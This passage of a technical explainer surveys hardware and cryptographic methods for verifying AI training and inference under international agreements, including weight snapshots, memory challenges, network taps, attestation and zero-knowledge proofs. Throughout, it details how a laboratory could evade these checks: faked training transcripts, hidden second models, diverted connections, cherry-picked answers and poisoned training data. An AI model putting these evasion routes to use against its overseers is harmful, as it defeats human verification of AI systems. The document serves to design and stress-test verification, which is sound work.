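But the bottom of a memory stack is a bad place to add heat, because much of it has to escape through the DRAM above. According to the FMS slides, which discuss stacking memory directly on processors, DRAM degrades at about 85°C. A separate chiplet would also use power to pass the traffic along. At 8 TB/s, each picojoule per bit adds 64 watts, ten times the power needed for the checking. Building the checker into the existing base die would avoid most of this forwarding power.

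A separate chiplet would also add height. The stack must be as tall as the processor beside it, and Patel and colleagues say 12 layers nearly fill the 720 micrometres that JEDEC originally allowed. JEDEC has since raised the limit to 775, but memory makers want the extra space for more DRAM. Each additional bonding step ruins some stacks. If 99% of bonds succeed, an 8-layer stack has a yield of about 92%, and one more bond reduces it to about 91%.

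Space inside the base die is easier to find. SemiWiki reports that custom HBM reduces the area of input/output circuits by at least 25% compared with standard HBM. The checker would still have to compete for that space with memory controllers and compute circuits, which make the product faster or cheaper.

This design can't be built without the memory makers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market, demand already strains their supply, and they have trouble making enough good stacks. They have little commercial reason to risk lower yields for a verifier. Petrie and Aarne expect changes to HBM to require more extensive collaboration than changes to peripheral parts such as a server's management controller. Large customers could insist on a checker, and so could governments that control access to their markets.

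A treaty that included China would involve other manufacturers. Patel and colleagues describe efforts by the Chinese memory maker CXMT, and by companies linked to Huawei, to produce HBM domestically. Each side would then have reason to distrust checkers made by the other's suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification features built into AI chips, and says that insecure chips may need replacing. Inspectors would also find it harder to compare the finished chips with the published design, because a detailed inspection of a chiplet sealed under a stack of DRAM would probably destroy the stack. They would have to rely on samples or examine the chiplets before assembly.

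## Memory snapshots and memory challenges

Petrie's chiplet would sit under every memory stack and monitor all its traffic. Three other proposals examine memory only at chosen moments, which takes far less work and mostly avoids new chips. The idea began with *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a way for governments to detect large training runs that break an agreed rule, such as a limit on operations or a ban on certain data, without seeing the developer's model or data.

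### Hashing the weights at random moments

Each chip in a training cluster holds one part of the model's weights, called a shard, and updates it after every training step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware records the shard from time to time:

1. At a random moment, so that the company cannot swap the weights first, the firmware interrupts the work and freezes the chip.
2. It copies the weights from HBM to the server's CPU, which saves them in the company's own storage. This copy is the snapshot.
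3. It hashes the weights. It either keeps the hash in on-chip storage that only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip resumes only when the server confirms receipt.
4. Later, the verifier can demand the snapshot behind any hash, and the company has to produce the original.

The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different places. Shavit suggests logging the memory region where the company says they are stored, along with the compiled code, so that a verifier can later check this claim against the source code. Chip makers would have to sign only firmware that takes snapshots and stop owners from going back to older versions. NVIDIA has used a similar firmware mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.

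Shavit doesn't say how long the freeze would last. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 GB/s for ordinary transfers to a GPU. At that speed, copying a full 80 GB off the GPU would take about 1.6 seconds, and the other chips in a synchronised run may all have to wait. If they do, a run on 10,000 chips with one snapshot per chip every ten days would stop 1,000 times a day, for a total of about 26 minutes, or 1.8% of the time. A run on 100,000 chips would be stopped for 18% of the time, so the largest runs would need less frequent snapshots.

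### Checking the training record

One shard does not show how the company trained the model, so the company also keeps a training transcript. This contains the settings and random seed, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved every `k` steps. The company first gives the verifier hashes of the transcript. The transcript itself goes only into a "trusted cluster", a small group of machines that both sides trust, with no outside connection.

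There the verifier picks a few segments at random. For each one, the cluster starts from the checkpoint `W(i)`, trains for `k` steps on the recorded data, and compares its result `W′` with the company's next checkpoint:

`‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε`

The tolerance `ε` allows for rounding differences. If the transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier re-runs ten, the check uses about 1% of the compute of the original training. Once the transcript passes, the verifier can test it against the rules, for instance by searching the data for forbidden material.

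The method's weak point is that a fake transcript could pass verification. Shavit adapted the method from proof of learning, a way for developers to prove that they trained a model, and researchers have published attacks on the original version of proof of learning. A dishonest company has further advantages here because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a fake than it spent on training. Shavit left a provably secure protocol as an open problem.

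*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes some possible attacks. A company could join records of different training runs. Only the segment containing the join would fail a re-run, so re-running ten random segments out of 1,000 would have a 1% chance of finding it. A low-compute test on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the size of the weight changes, is a better defence. A company could also submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. Re-running that code would reproduce the checkpoint perfectly, so someone also has to inspect the code.

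Shavit would also make the company commit to its data and settings before training starts, by having the chip log a hash of them. Because the snapshots would not exist yet, the company could not design a fake to fit them. This method does not easily extend to reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training, which is a serious gap because AI companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

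### How many chips to inspect

Shavit assumes that a company with unlimited access to its chips can defeat their attestation, so inspectors also examine a random sample. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for tampering. Shavit expects most hardware attacks to leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide. DDRop is a worrying exception for chips that depend on the server's CPU to manage the logging, because a company could unplug the attack device before the inspectors arrived.

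The number of inspections depends on the size of the training run. Shavit's examples include one of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, the projected requirement for a model with 280 billion parameters:

- An H100 performs about 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run needs about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year.
- The company owns 100,000 chips, so a randomly chosen one has a 0.314% chance of having taken part.
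- Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. The chance that it has taken at least one in 30 days is `1 − e^(−0.1 × 30)`, or 95%.
- An inspected chip therefore provides evidence with probability 0.00314 × 0.95 ≈ 0.00298.

By the same reasoning as for the chiplet's random checks, a 90% chance of detection takes

`ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771`

inspections a year, or about 63 a month. The company would gain almost nothing by hurrying. If it used 3,820 chips for one month, 62 inspections in that month would give the same 90%. A slow run does buy time, however: after the first month of a year-long run, the chance of detection is only about 17%.

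The guarantee also doesn't cover every run that exceeds the limit. A snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation, so Shavit's calculation counts only later snapshots and assumes that the run continues to at least twice the limit.

Larger runs are much easier to find. With the same 100,000 chips, a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations needs 60 inspections a year, while one the size of GPT-3 needs 24,300.

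Shavit estimates that watching for the 280-billion-parameter run across a world stock of 10 million faster chips would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the stock, which is probably larger by now. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone.

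Shavit suggests that snapshots could cover inference too, but these sampling rates would be unlikely to catch the company in the opening case. If it served a cheaper model from one eight-GPU server for a year, 771 inspections among its 100,000 chips would have about a 6% chance of finding that server.

### Workload certificates

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the chips check what is in memory themselves and sign a certificate for each job. This relies on secure boot, which lets a processor start only software with an approved signature. The approved system software would then work as follows:

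1. When the company loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference. It also declares which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data.
2. The system software checks the declaration by analysing the code, the data in use, or both. In training, for example, the weights should take part in the operations that combine results from all the chips.
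3. It tests whether the model and data have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety evaluation.
4. It signs a certificate that links the output to the model and inputs. It can also sign a log for the verifier to analyse later in a TEE or a trusted cluster.

A limited open-source version already exists. The unsolved problem is how to check the declaration when the company is trying to mislead. The company could declare the audited weights at one set of addresses and hide a cheaper model in the area declared as user data. Both areas would contain large arrays of numbers, so the software would have to work out which of them the chip multiplies by the prompt, even if the code were written to obscure it.

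A company could also leave unwelcome certificates out of its records. To reveal omissions, the chip could keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued, or record the chip-hours behind each one. If 1,000 chips ran for a day, the certificates should account for about 24,000 chip-hours. More strictly, chips could limit their own functions until someone confirms receipt of the latest certificates. The company might also connect a chip without the approved software to the cluster, so the approved chips would have to verify the software on every chip they work with.

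All of this runs on the same processors as the job, so a flaw in their security undermines the certificate. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. If the flaw is in the hardware, fixing it may require new chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

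### Network taps

An alternative is to leave the AI chips alone and record traffic between the servers and the outside. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya makes network taps the default source of evidence. A tap copies the traffic on a link and, unlike a flexHEG interlock, does not need to be able to block anything.

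Cankaya would put a boundary around a pod of perhaps a few hundred accelerators and tap every link that crosses it. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A fibre splitter gives the company the same hashes, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The company stores the original traffic or keeps what it needs to reproduce it.

Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the company supplies the matching traffic to an isolated auditing environment on the company's site. At least three small clusters there, one trusted by the company, one by the verifier and one by a third party, re-run the declared work and compare results before releasing a verdict. Cankaya argues that the clusters can reproduce an answer bit for bit if the company records the hardware type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the work and how many requests it processed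 together. That would remove the need to choose a tolerance, which is a difficulty for both Shavit's scheme and Petrie's chiplet.

Taps can be added to existing data centres, and stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record their traffic. The main limitation of taps is that they miss anything that stays inside the boundary. Tapping the links between accelerators would close some of that gap, but at 100 GB/s, one tap would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds.

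A company might also send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep these hidden channels below a few kilobits per second. At 16 bits per token, a channel of one kilobit per second could carry about 60 tokens a second, enough for a few secret conversations. Smuggling in a 7 GB model at that speed would take nearly two years.

### Timed questions about memory

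Taps record data in motion, so Cankaya adds an optional check on data at rest. In this check, called a memory challenge or "memory pinging", a machine must answer a query about its own memory within a set time. The check has two uses.

To check that certain data is present, the verifier's device asks for a randomly chosen part of what the company claims to have in memory, such as the audited weights. The deadline is there to stop the server from fetching the answer from elsewhere:

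| Where the data is | Typical time to read it |
|---|---|
| The server's own memory | 0.07–0.2 microseconds |
| Another server's memory, over a fast network | 1–2 microseconds |
| A very fast solid-state drive | 3 microseconds or more |

The question and answer also have to travel between the device and the server, and that time varies. On carefully tuned equipment the variation is tens to a few hundred nanoseconds, so Cankaya expects the delay from a remote read to stand out. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this between servers in a data centre. Most earlier schemes put the timing device next to the memory. In SAGE, a scheme for GPUs, an SGX enclave on the same server does the timing.

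A correct answer within the time limit shows that the data was quickly accessible, but not that the GPU was using it. An 80 GB accelerator holding 70 GB of audited weights has 10 GB left for working data, which is enough space for a second model of 7 GB. If the device cannot distinguish HBM from the server's ordinary memory, the company could even keep the audited model in ordinary memory solely to answer challenges.

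The other use is to show that no free memory remains. The verifier fills the whole machine with random data that cannot be compressed, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. To keep a 7 GB model on an 80 GB accelerator, the company would have to discard 8.75% of the data, and 50 requests would have a 99% chance of including at least one missing piece. The test works only if the company cannot fetch that piece from another machine or recompute it in time, which may require disconnecting the network during the test.

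Filling the memory also erases whatever was there before, and this is the challenge's most useful addition to the taps. A secret training run inside the boundary might send almost nothing past a tap, but its weights have to be stored somewhere between sessions. After a wipe, the company would have to restart the training or bring in a saved copy through a tapped link.

A wipe stops all other work. In *Memory Wipes*, a post about the engineering firm Amodo Design's first experiments with H200 GPUs, samdorey estimates that wiping one compute tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Including the drives, which are slow to write, would raise the time for a GB200 to about 24 hours. Removing the drives before the test, or keeping them outside the tapped boundary, would make wipes far more practical.

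### The time between checks

The three designs differ most in the gaps they leave:

| | Weight snapshots | Workload certificates | Memory challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware change | New firmware, but many older chips lack the security features it needs | Reliable secure boot on AI chips and CPUs, possibly new chips | None to the AI chips, but a timing device near the servers |
| Interruption | Perhaps 1.6 seconds per snapshot | Depends on how much the software analyses | Little for a question about loaded data, 43 minutes or more for a wipe |
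| Exposure of secrets | Hashes leave the site, and weights and data enter a trusted cluster | Certificates leave the site, and checks can run in a TEE | The device on site may receive pieces of the model, but only hashes leave |
| Between two checks | The company can load and remove another model | The approved software stays in place, but may misidentify the model | The company can load and remove another model |

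If each chip had a snapshot every ten days and a company ran a cheaper model on eight chips for one hour, the chance of a snapshot on one of those chips during that hour would be about 3%. Even if one were taken, an inspector would have to choose the right chip or receive its hash.

Memory challenges can be much more frequent, since a question about loaded data takes little time. Suppose the cheaper model replaces the audited one for 10% of the day, and the server has no room for both. Reloading the audited model's 70 GB at 51.6 GB/s would take 1.4 seconds, which is far too long to answer a challenge in time. Each randomly timed challenge would therefore have about a 10% chance of catching the company, and 22 of them would give a 90% chance. A server with enough spare memory for both models would pass every time, so the verifier would need the taps and re-runs to find the fraud.

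## What a valid report leaves unproved about a model's run

Suppose a laboratory claims that model M, and only M, answered 1,000 safety questions from an outside evaluator, and sends the answers with a valid attestation report. This claim combines several smaller ones, which are harder to establish the more they depend on things outside the chip's memory. The table lists what the evaluator needs to establish each one, besides a valid signature.

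| Claim | What else has to be true | Can a memory check supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip read back the bytes it had written | The check detects stale data and covers every memory the run used | Yes |
| The laboratory loaded M's code and weights | The report includes a hash of the weights, and the evaluator has the right hash for comparison | No, it only protects the copy after loading |
| The chip performed M's operations on those weights | The chip computes correctly and the program does what the laboratory says, or someone checks the results | No |
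| Nothing else ran on the chip | Someone can account for all the chip's software and working time | No |
| Nothing ran on undeclared chips | The evaluator knows of every chip that could have taken part | No |
| M is safe, or learned only from permitted data | The tests measure safety, and the data is what the laboratory says it is | No |

### The right bytes and the right model

A memory-integrity check establishes that the bytes are correct only if it detects stale data, and Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP do not detect it. A check also protects only the memory it covers, so a hash tree over the server's memory does not protect weights in a GPU's HBM.

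To show that those bytes are M, the report must include a hash of the weights that the evaluator can recognise. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, which changes the hash, so the developer's signature on a 16-bit M does not cover a 4-bit copy.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) proposes that whoever converts the model should sign a list of the inputs, including the hash of the original weights. Anyone with those inputs can then repeat the conversion and compare the files bit for bit. Repeating only a random sample of blocks takes less work but, like the chiplet's random checks, would usually miss a small change. The paper therefore favours repeating the whole conversion and using attestation only where that is impossible.

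### The machine that answered

An accurate report can still describe the wrong machine. The laboratory could run M on one server, send the evaluator's questions to another server running a different model, and forward the first server's report. Preventing this requires binding, a cryptographic link between the report and the machine the evaluator is communicating with.

Most online services use the TLS protocol to encrypt connections and prove the server's identity. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid identity and a valid attestation report are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research from TU Dresden in which a client could verify a genuine protected server and still have its connection silently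 diverted to a compromised one.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a working group on this problem. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a standard that ties each report to one TLS connection without changing TLS. Researchers are to analyse the protocol formally while the group writes it. In *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel*, Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) also want the report tied to the identifier that the infrastructure provider gave the machine.

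The standard is at an early stage. According to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026, the group had to adopt a document on use cases before choosing a solution. The IETF's *SEAT Architecture*, a set of slides for the next meeting, lists the link between hardware evidence and the server's TLS key among the properties still under discussion.

The evaluator can also bind the answers directly, with a hash of each question and answer in the signed report, as in *Proof-of-Guardrail*. This works whatever route the answers took, but a diverted connection could still expose the questions, and a laboratory that reads them in advance can prepare M for them.

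### The manufacturer's keys

Even with binding, a verifier still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer installs the signing key, and anyone with a copy of that key can fake a report. The manufacturer usually also decides which firmware the chip will accept, so it could approve a version that reports false measurements.

This is a serious concern if the laboratory and the manufacturer are in one country and the evaluator is in another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests revoking the manufacturer's authority to approve firmware and giving it to the verifier. Comparing sampled chips with a published design, as in flexHEG, would not be enough, because the design itself could contain a backdoor.

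### Repeating the computation

A verifier can check the model's operations without trusting the chip that performed them. Besides the random recomputation that Petrie proposes at a level below the memory, the main options are to run the model again or to require a cryptographic proof of the computation.

Running the model again rarely gives exactly the same text, because small rounding differences can change a word and everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of a large model on the same input gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked its most likely next token.

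Their method, Token-DiFR, compares tokens one at a time. A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and the sampling software adds random noise and picks the highest total:

`total = logit + temperature × noise`

If the laboratory and the evaluator share a random seed, they add the same noise to the logits. Suppose the evaluator's copy of M gives "yes" a logit of 2.0 and "no" a logit of 1.5, the noise is 0.3 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no", and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so M should answer "no". If the laboratory's answer is "yes", the gap is only 0.1, which rounding might explain. A gap of 5 would be much more suspicious. The evaluator averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

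In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. On one model, it was less able to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPU types.

The evaluator already has the answer, so during re-execution the model can process all its tokens in parallel instead of generating them one by one, which is often three to five times as fast. However, someone has to run M's weights on a machine the evaluator trusts. *IMMACULATE* performs its reference computation inside a TDX enclave, so its result depends on TDX's security.

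The shared seed is essential. Some other methods have the provider send a compressed record of the model's internal activations. The laboratory could write 1,000 safe answers by hand, run M over them and submit records that match perfectly, so a matching record does not prove that M generated the text.

As with training, the evaluator also has to inspect the declared code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a program that switches to a safer model when a question concerns safety. A second run of the program would make the same switch, so comparing the two runs would not reveal it.

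### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing secret inputs such as the weights. The laboratory first commits to the weights, usually with a hash tree, so that it cannot change them later. It then proves that the answer follows from those weights and the question.

The verifier does not repeat every operation. A simpler example is checking that two matrices, `A` and `B`, multiply to `C`. The verifier picks a random vector `r` and tests whether

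`A(Br) = Cr`

A random test of whether `C` is the product of `A` and `B` takes far fewer operations than multiplying them, and a wrong `C` is very unlikely to pass. Proof systems for language models apply more elaborate random tests of the same kind to the whole run.

Until recently, these proofs were too slow for practical use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports 92.5 seconds and a cost of 6.4 cents for a 32-billion-parameter model processing 4,096 tokens on one GPU.

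Solberg also describes FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from the AI company Anthropic. It works on a model that uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. When it handles 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together, it proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100, or one window every nine seconds. These figures come from a competitor's account, while Sable's developer measured Sable's performance itself.

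| | Re-execution with a shared seed | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Roughly a fifth to a third of generating the answer | 41–50 times as long as computing it | About 9 seconds of GPU time per window |
| What it checks | The whole answer, statistically | Every token, exactly | By default, only the next token after each window |
| Who can learn the weights | Whoever controls the trusted machine | The verifier, after enough proofs | Nobody outside the laboratory |
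| Which model it covers | The ordinary model | An integer version | An integer version |

If each of the 1,000 questions, with its answer, took 4,096 tokens on Sable's test model, proving them all would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost $64. Recomputing them would take about half an hour at the ratio in the table. The proofs are affordable for an occasional test, but using them for every request would multiply a commercial service's computing costs.

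Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights and produces smaller proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial model services, has the provider commit to the weights when it publishes the model, before anyone asks for a proof. The stored data takes at least 32 bytes per parameter, or about 13 TB for a model with 400 billion parameters.

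Both systems replace M's usual arithmetic with integer arithmetic, because a proof needs an exactly defined calculation. On one text dataset, Sable's integer version picked the same most likely token as the ordinary model at only 86.3% of positions. A laboratory that tests the integer version would therefore have to serve that version to customers as well, because the ordinary one is a slightly different model.

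*Towards Verifiable AI* reduces the computation needed by not proving the whole run. The laboratory commits to all the intermediate values with a hash tree, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and verification takes 12.4. A false value off that path may go undetected, so this is closer to a random inspection than to a full proof.

A complete proof of M's answer makes the memory check unnecessary for that answer. If a stale weight changed the result, the laboratory could not produce a valid proof, regardless of who made the chip. But the proof does not rule out other work on the same machine.

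### Other work on the same chips

A second model passes the memory check as easily as M does.

The evaluator could instead rely on attested software that permits only M, but the report describes that software at only one moment. Mihalcea and colleagues know of no current system that guarantees the software will change only in ways the verifier accepts. Frequent new reports shorten the time in which the laboratory could switch software, but cannot eliminate it. Workload certificates, combined with approved software that stays in place, are meant to close this gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests, among other measures, a counter in the chip that goes up on every clock cycle without approved firmware. The laboratory could not wind the counter back after a secret job.

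A cluster can also mix compliant and non-compliant chips. Suppose eight GPUs run the approved software, and the laboratory connects a ninth that does not. The ninth can hold another model and exchange data with the others without logging it. A compromised CPU could also send unlogged instructions to a compliant GPU.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests two ways to detect an unauthorised chip. The approved chips could check every chip they work with, or the CPU in charge of the cluster could include every chip's identity in its own certificate. The second method works only if the CPU reports the identities correctly. With either method, the laboratory could swap a chip after the first check unless encryption or repeated challenges prevented it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes encrypted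 links for this purpose, much like flexHEG's, but leaves resistance to tampering by states as an open problem.

### Chip-hours and undeclared chips

Instead of identifying every job, the evaluator can ask whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives this formula:

`chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)`

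Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's operations. Electricity meters can help show how many chip-hours the laboratory used, and re-execution can help confirm the declared operations.

Suppose 1,000 chips run for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour, and the laboratory can account for 1.08 × 10^24 operations. At 50% utilisation, those operations would take 600,000 chip-hours. The other 120,000 would be enough for a secret job of about 2.2 × 10^23 operations. But an honest laboratory with about 42% utilisation would need all 720,000 chip-hours for the operations it accounted for.

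Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, so it is hard to estimate how many chip-hours the declared work should take. The evaluator could assume an efficient run and help the laboratory achieve it, or compare the chips' power use with the pattern expected from the declared work. The laboratory may also exaggerate its declared work, for instance by claiming to have run the same job more times than it did. The chip's specifications may also be false. If a chip is twice as fast as its manufacturer states, the declared work takes only half the hours attributed to it, and the laboratory can use the rest for something else.

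To show that it complied with a limit on large training runs, the laboratory has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this a non-trivial argument for most methods of classifying workloads. The argument doesn't help with a short test, because running a second model on an eight-GPU server for one hour uses only 8 chip-hours, or about 0.001% of the total in the example.

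The calculation also covers only the chips the evaluator knows about. Inspectors would need records of each chip from factory to destruction, backed by site visits and cameras, to find the others. The same report favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because many small sites can train one model together.

If the signed report includes hashes of the questions and answers, the laboratory cannot pass off a hidden machine's answer as M's. It could still use the hidden machine to help choose which of M's answers to submit.

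### Selected answers and false inputs

Suppose M answers a certain question unsafely 10% of the time. If the laboratory runs it three times with different seeds, the chance of at least one safe answer is 99.9%. The laboratory can submit that answer with a valid report and discard the others. To prevent this, the evaluator should choose the seed, as Solberg's design allows, and the hardware should keep a run count that the laboratory cannot reset.

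A hash identifies a training dataset, but it does not show that the labels are correct or that the laboratory had permission to use the data. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) describes attacks that add wrongly labelled examples to make a model misbehave. Protected hardware would train on those examples as instructed and sign a valid report.

The laboratory could support its account of the data by showing where a random sample appears in a public dataset, or by asking suppliers to confirm that they provided it. Neither is conclusive, because someone may have planted material in the public dataset, and a supplier may be helping the laboratory.

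Cryptographic proofs of training do not prove that the data is true either, and they are still slow to produce. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes up to 130.6 seconds to prove its part of the work for a 512-token challenge. Committing to the weights of the largest model takes about another half hour. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so an evaluator could demand such proofs for only a tiny sample.

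Even if M alone answered every question honestly, the evaluator still has to decide whether the answers show that M is safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that many important properties may remain hard to verify even after engineers solve the security problems, because the science of evaluating models is immature. The sample size also matters. If M gives no unsafe answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 per million requests.
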